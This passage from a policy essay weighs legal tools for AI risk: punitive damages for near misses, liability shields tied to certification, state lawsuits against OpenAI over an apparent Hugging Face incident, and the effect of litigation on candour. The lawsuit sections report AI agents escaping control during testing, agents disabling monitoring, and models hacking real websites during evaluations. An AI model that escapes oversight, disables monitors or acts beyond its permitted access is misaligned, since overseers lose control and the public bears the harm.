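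The proposal has serious problems. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, with less information than the developer had. If the small accident had only a 2 per cent chance of happening first, the necessary damages would rise to $200 billion, which the developer could not pay. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $100 million of harm would ordinarily support less than $1 billion. A company facing a $20 billion penalty for a near miss would also have a strong reason to conceal it, or not to look for it.

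### Shields for certified developers

Some legislators would reduce liability for developers that meet an approved standard. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers against injury lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Such a shield gives developers some certainty when they cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable, and a reason to submit to outside checks they could otherwise refuse.

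A developer with a complete shield from liability expects to pay nothing if its model causes harm, so it will release any model that passes verification. The public then depends entirely on the verification organisation, which the developer would typically choose and pay. The shield also removes the developer's financial reason to delay a launch if its staff find a new danger after certification that nobody else knows about.

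The liability shield would matter least for a $500 billion disaster, because liability was not deterring the developer from risking one anyway. It would weaken deterrence more for harms of $1 billion or $10 billion, which a large developer can pay for and would otherwise try to avoid.

Connecticut's compromise is better because a certificate helps a company in court without fully protecting it. If a certificate cut the odds of liability from 50 to 10 per cent, a developer would still expect to pay a tenth of the damages for any harm it could afford to compensate. A legislature could also cancel the benefit for any developer that withheld evidence from the certifier or ignored a danger it found later. Certificates may influence juries even where no law gives them weight. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety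 auditors, and a developer that is sued will surely show the jury a favourable audit.

### Suits over what a company said about safety

Many of the latest lawsuits don't require a court to decide whether a model was safe enough. State consumer-protection laws forbid companies to mislead the public, so a state can sue over a false assurance without proving that a model caused a particular death. A court can compare what a company said about its testing with what it did, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A large company can also usually afford the penalties.

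California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes these main allegations, none of which a court has yet decided:

- OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.
- It told the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.
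- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

Bonta calls this conduct unfair competition and a public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also wants civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

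OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic's models also hacked real websites during evaluations. But other companies' troubles have no bearing on whether OpenAI falsely told people it was watching its agents constantly. If OpenAI's statements were vaguer than California suggests, the state may struggle to prove that they misled anyone.

Other states had sued OpenAI earlier, mostly over its public chatbot. Florida sued first, in June, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and others, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested the product adequately, according to Associated Press' *States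 sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

These states are following New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the court-ordered payments reached $942 million, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Eight awards of that size would total about $7.5 billion, well over the $2 billion the developer in the example gains by releasing early. The states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No developer can currently prove that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

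Four nonprofits made an even broader demand on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, and that the companies did not immediately comment. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include AI systems improving themselves and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

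The nonprofits' case would not improve a developer's judgement of a particular model, because a freeze would leave nothing to judge. The case also depends on the claim that the companies "have been frank" about the danger and carried on regardless, whereas Bonta, for California, accuses OpenAI of hiding it behind reassuring statements.

### Whether lawsuits make companies less candid

A lawyer who read both complaints might advise a developer to write as little as possible about risk. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's stock-market filing and its chief executive's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes very badly.

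Less candid internal reports would do more harm than shorter public ones. If staff raise their doubts only in conversation, colleagues and outside reviewers who later check a safety case will not see those doubts.

Avoiding written records also carries legal risk, because a company accused of negligence needs them to show that it was careful. OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers helped it win the Walters defamation case. Destroying existing records is especially risky once a lawsuit is likely. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). However, such an order does not require a company to create new records.

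Hospitals have also had to choose whether to disclose their mistakes. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, so the policy may not explain the whole decline, but disclosure did not lead to a surge in lawsuits. AI developers may not see the same result, because an apology and compensation may persuade a patient not to sue but are less likely to satisfy an attorney general investigating a series of escaped agents.

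The law can also protect candid reports directly. In American lawsuits over air crashes, victims cannot use the accident investigators' official report as evidence, though they can prove the same facts in other ways. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies exchange information about threats without liability, according to Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of a bill to renew it. A draft federal AI law from June would extend such protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

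For AI, the protection should cover confidential reports of near misses and of doubts about safeguards, made promptly to a regulator. It should not cover what a company tells the public, because if a published system card could never be used in court, a developer could put false assurances in it without risk, and suits like California's would fail even when the allegations were true. A company that reports an incident should still have to pay for the damage. Otherwise, it could escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it first.

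Whistleblower protections make it harder for a company to keep a danger secret. If employees can safely report that managers ignored a warning, the company gains less by leaving the warning out of its files. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who make such reports. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) cites this summer's whistleblower accounts as one reason for binding federal standards, and calls for Congress to consider whistleblower protections too.

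Whistleblower protection helps only if somebody inside the company knows about the danger and is willing to report it. A manager who fears leaks may also tell fewer colleagues about a bad test result, which leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake in the release decision. Whistleblower protection works best alongside a legal duty to write the risk assessment down, because an employee can then point to what is missing from it.
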